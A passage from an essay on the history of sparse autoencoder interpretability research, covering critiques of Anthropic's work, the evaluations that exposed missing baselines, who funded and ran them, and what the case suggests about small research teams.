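He also gave the paper a score. If he had given an achievement a probability of $p$, the paper earned $1-p$ points for managing it and lost $p$ points for failing:

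$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{achieved}} (1-p) \;-\; \sum_{\text{not achieved}} p$$

A paper that did about as well as Casper expected would score around zero. For instance, an achievement with a probability of 0.2 earns 0.8 points one time in five and loses 0.2 points each of the other four times, for an average of zero. Anthropic's paper scored −0.74. The score depends entirely on Casper's own probabilities, but he published them in advance, so he could not adjust them to fit the result.

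Casper called the experiments brilliant and did not think SAE research was misguided. He complained that Anthropic kept presenting attractive examples without comparing SAEs to anything else. In a reply to a comment, he suggested choosing a set of edits to a model's behaviour beforehand, trying to make them with SAEs, and comparing the results with finetuning, steering and other methods. AxBench ran a test much like this eight months later.

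He also wondered whether the research was partly "safety washing", meaning that it served Anthropic's public image more than safety. He argued that publicity about the work had helped mislead people outside the field. The venture capital firm a16z had told the UK parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being "black boxes".

The post *EIS XIII* received 157 points on LessWrong, and the moderators featured it. But the most upvoted reply was about a16z. In it, Nanda blamed the firm rather than Anthropic's publicity.

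Other readers discussed the scientific criticism. One noticed that a latent for AI risk was sometimes only weakly active on text that was clearly about AI risk, and concluded that such latents might detect dangerous behaviour poorly. Another thought Casper was too harsh, because independent researchers could run the missing comparisons but could not train SAEs on a model as large as Claude. He said he would be more likely to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on evaluation within a year.

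The criticism had little visible effect on what people built. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's team had said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team released Gemma Scope less than three months after Casper's post.

Casper is hard to class as an insider or an outsider. He worked at a university and wasn't on any of the SAE teams, but he belonged to the AI safety community and published on its main forum.

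### Two communities that study language models

The baselines may also have been missing because many SAE researchers did not know the older academic literature. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied the inside of language models separately. The older one grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of how computers handle language. Its members had published such studies since 2016 and had held a workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

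The mechanistic interpretability community grew out of research on image classifiers and turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members joined from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case their findings helped others build dangerous systems. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers did not know the community existed.

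When mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers accused them of reinventing old methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same dispute and includes the mechanistic researchers' reply that their detailed explanations offered more insight into how a model behaves.

The complaint had merit in the case of SAEs. NLP researchers developed SPINE, a sparse autoencoder for word embeddings, in 2017. They had also already made some of the mistakes that SAE researchers would later make. Early studies with probes often lacked proper baselines, and in 2018 and 2019 several papers found that probes could seem to get more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In 2025 Heap and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested SAEs on random language models.

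Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in October 2024 that SAEs were open to many of the old criticisms of probes, including a lack of evidence that the model uses what SAEs find. This warning is the strongest evidence for the view that the wider field already understood these weaknesses, but it shows only that the lessons were available, and somebody still had to apply them to SAEs.

It is also unclear whether normal academic publication would have caught the problem. Casper noted that Anthropic did not submit its interpretability work to peer review. But Cunningham and colleagues did, and the ICLR conference accepted their paper in 2024 even though it compared SAEs only with methods that use no labels. Peer review did not cause the change of direction in March 2025 either. By then SAEBench was available as a beta and the MIT probing study as a preprint, but the conference that published both was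 not held until that summer.

### Who ran the tests

The table lists the main evaluations from September 2024 to March 2025, including Anthropic's favourable one:

| Date | Evaluation | Institutions | Ties and funding | First appeared as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | Chaudhary and Geiger, on editing facts | Pr(AI)²R Group (Geiger) | Geiger had helped develop DAS, a competing method | Preprint |
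| Sept 2024 | Chanin and colleagues, on absorption | University College London (Chanin), Decode Research (Bloom) | Bloom had released SAEs of his own | Preprint |
| Oct 2024 | Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, on harmful prompts | Anthropic | SAE developers testing their own method | Company web page |
| Oct 2024 | Farrell and colleagues, on unlearning | Independent (Farrell, Lau), Google DeepMind (Conmy) | Conmy had helped build Gemma Scope | Preprint |
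| Dec 2024 | Karvonen and colleagues, SAEBench | Mainly independent researchers and Decode Research | Marks (Anthropic) and Nanda (Google DeepMind) supervised; MATS project with an Open Philanthropy grant | Online beta |
| Jan 2025 | Wu and colleagues, AxBench | Stanford, Pr(AI)²R Group | Thanked Nanda for advice on choosing latents; partly funded by Open Philanthropy | Preprint |
| Jan 2025 | Heap and colleagues, on random models | University of Bristol | Trained their own SAEs | Preprint |
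| Feb 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues, on probing | MIT, Google DeepMind | Nanda was the main senior author; MATS project; a US government fellowship supported Engels | Preprint |
| Mar 2025 | Smith and colleagues, on harmful requests | Google DeepMind | The team had built Gemma Scope | Forum post |

Six of the nine papers had at least one author who had helped build or release SAEs. Nanda co-wrote three of them and advised on a fourth. MATS, which had also helped launch SAEs in 2023, supported two of the most important. Karvonen, Rager and Chanin worked on SAEBench as MATS fellows.

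The funding overlapped too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given grants for mechanistic interpretability, supported both SAEBench and AxBench. The results suggest that any interest it had in SAEs succeeding did not interfere with the tests.

AxBench, which came from NLP researchers at Stanford, is the clearest case of outsiders testing SAEs. But Saphra and Wiegreffe cite earlier work by Aryaman Arora, one of its lead authors, as coming from academics with connections to the mechanistic community.

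The earliest negative result is not in the table. RAVEL, by Huang, Wu and colleagues including Potts and Geiger, came out in February 2024, less than five months after Anthropic's first SAE paper. It found that editing facts with its SAE worked no better than leaving the model alone. A year later, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they knew of only two studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. RAVEL was not one of them, and they cited it only as a benchmark. They may have had good reason to discount its result, since its SAE had several disadvantages, but the omission fits Potts's complaint that SAE researchers paid little attention to outside results.

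### Outsiders, insiders or both?

#### The case for the outsiders

Stanford researchers had tested SAEs against a supervised method by February 2024, and Potts had publicly questioned the rush to SAEs by August. AxBench then ran the comparison that the Golden Gate demonstration lacked. Academic NLP researchers had learned years earlier to distrust probes without baselines. The SAE teams might have avoided some of their mistakes if they had hired a few of these researchers or read more of their papers.

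The view that the wider field exposed the weaknesses leaves out too much of the later evidence. Kantamneni and Engels were students at MIT, but they worked with two members of Google DeepMind's team. By their own account, they had also hoped for the opposite result, which makes their evidence more convincing than a rival group's criticism would be.

Influence also went the other way. Engels later collected about 50 strange behaviours of language models from the literature so that researchers could check whether interpretability helped explain them. He credited conversations with Rajamanoharan and Nanda, among others, and a post by Marks about testing interpretability on practical tasks.

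#### The case for self-correction

The strongest evidence that SAE researchers corrected themselves comes from Potts, one of the outside critics. He writes that most negative evaluations had little effect until influential people within the SAE movement began to criticise the method. If he is right, Google DeepMind's post mattered more than AxBench, even though AxBench was the broader comparison.

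The self-criticism was also based on testing. Google DeepMind's team spent months on a practical test that its own method could fail, then published the result. Marks, who worked at Anthropic, helped supervise SAEBench and had written one of the most cited papers in favour of SAEs.

But a community that corrects itself should respond to good criticism from anyone. Casper described the problem of missing baselines on the community's own forum in May 2024, and the SAE teams took months to act on it. The speed of the reversal in March 2025 is not reassuring either. Potts compared it to giving up carpentry after learning that a jigsaw is good only for cutting curves.

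#### A division of labour

The record better fits a third account, in which SAE developers supplied the SAEs and tools, while people with academic habits supplied many of the baselines and benchmarks.

Gemma Scope was the most important of these tools. At least five of the nine evaluations used it, and AxBench and the MIT probing study both appeared within about six months of its release. Some researchers had trained small SAEs earlier, but a negative result from a home-made SAE is easy to dismiss, as RAVEL showed, because the SAE may be a bad one. Wu and colleagues could call the Gemma Scope SAEs the best available for Gemma models, so their result was hard to blame on poor training.

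The Neuronpedia website mattered almost as much. It is run by Decode Research, whose staff co-wrote SAEBench. AxBench took both its concepts and the highest normal value of each latent from Neuronpedia. Kantamneni and colleagues chose one of their SAEs because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained most of SAEBench's SAEs with an open software library by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller.

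The same tools also let a small university group defend SAEs without training any. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, challenged AxBench's well-known result using Gemma Scope's SAEs, AxBench's own scoring, and Neuronpedia's labels as a comparison. They wrote their code on a machine with one consumer graphics card. For most of the forums they studied, the whole experiment takes less than a day on one data-centre machine.

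An earlier defence of SAE steering, Arad and colleagues' paper on choosing latents, also came from academics. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, co-wrote both that paper and the gender-bias study that introduced SHIFT. The wider field therefore included researchers who found ways to make SAEs work better as well as researchers who exposed their weaknesses.

The division was not strict, since Kantamneni and colleagues devised their own attention-pooled baseline and Google DeepMind's researchers already knew about linear probes. But the open SAEs made the outside tests faster and more convincing, and without the baselines, those SAEs might have led only to more papers about reconstruction.

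### Did the tests change practice?

Other studies helped persuade a Google DeepMind team that sparse autoencoders had weaknesses. But of the three it cited, on probing, unlearning and steering, only AxBench had no Google DeepMind author, so it is unclear whether outside evidence alone would have persuaded the team.

Anthropic changed less. Its system cards show that it kept using SAEs after March 2025, though Potts has the impression that it left them behind that month in favour of transcoders and similar methods. The reasons its team gave for changing priorities in December 2026 were mostly about its new models.

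Some people drew a broader conclusion than the tests supported. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability. The team's March announcement had covered only SAE research, and it did not explain its wider change of direction until December.

### What the case says about small teams

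#### Eighteen months

Anthropic's first SAE paper came out on 4 October 2023, and Google DeepMind's announcement followed almost 18 months later. Measured from the Golden Gate demonstration, when most of the field joined in, the correction took only ten months.

Larger fields have been slower to expose weaknesses in their methods. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers were using probes by 2016, but the best-known criticism of their baselines came in 2019. In computer vision, the dominant way to explain an image classifier was to highlight the pixels that most affected its answer. Papers on this method date from at least 2014, and one of the best-known critiques, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, came out in 2018. Korznikov and colleagues later gave their SAE paper a very similar title.

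These comparisons are rough, since researchers now publish faster and choosing which paper counts as the correction is a judgment call. They are still evidence against the idea that small teams are unusually prone to this mistake, because probes and pixel maps were mainstream academic methods and their users neglected controls for years.

#### The cost

Potts has estimated what it would cost to train Gemma Scope again. GPT-3 took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and Gemma Scope took about a fifth of that. If one chip performs $10^{14}$ operations a second, the time needed is

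$$\frac{0.2 \times 3.14 \times 10^{23}}{10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 175{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, the total is $210,000 to $350,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of running the Gemma models and storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Potts thinks it may also be too low because the team probably used slower, more precise arithmetic.

That is a lot for a university group but very little for Google. The researchers' time probably mattered more. Google DeepMind's team worked on SAEs for much of 2024, and many other people designed variants that reconstructed activations slightly better. Nobody has added up those hours or can say what the researchers would have done with them otherwise.

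#### What the bet produced

Without the original commitment to SAEs, there would have been no Gemma Scope to test. Researchers would also have missed some useful results, such as better hypotheses about collections of text and the link between emergent misalignment and villainous characters. Later work on neurons and simple steering vectors suggests they might have reached some of these findings with less effort. But that work came after SAEs and partly in response to them, so it is hard to know whether anyone would have done it otherwise.

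Universities were also unlikely to take this risk. Only the companies that owned Claude and GPT-4 could find out whether SAEs worked on those models. The answer was worth having, even though SAEs turned out to be less useful than their developers hoped.

#### The best argument on each side

A critic of small teams can say that the missing comparison was cheap, since AxBench cost very little and SAEs cost a great deal. Both Casper and Potts had asked for evidence of practical value before most of the money and time was spent. The teams that trained the SAEs were best placed to run such tests, but they also had the most to lose from a bad result, which is a good reason for others to run them.

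The best defence of this small community is that it produced most of what was needed to correct its own mistake, and did so more quickly than most larger fields do. Its members shared their SAEs freely, trained newcomers who tested them, and published results that hurt their own projects.

Both arguments are sound, because they concern different stages. A small team does little harm if it tries a risky approach that fails. The trouble came when so many others adopted the same approach before anyone had shown that it worked. Potts argues that, with so little evidence, it would have been rational for the field to spread its effort over several approaches. That criticism applies as much to the researchers who followed Anthropic as to Anthropic itself.

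#### One case

The SAE case cannot show whether small teams generally need the wider field to correct them. It is well known partly because the correction was so public. If a small team promoted a method that turned out to work, it would not attract the same attention, and neither would a bad method that nobody tested.

A fair study would list new methods from both small teams and large fields before anyone knew how they would turn out. It would then record how long each method went without a strong baseline, who eventually supplied one, and whether people changed what they did. The histories of probes and pixel maps suggest that the size of the group might matter less than whether outsiders can get the method and test it easily.
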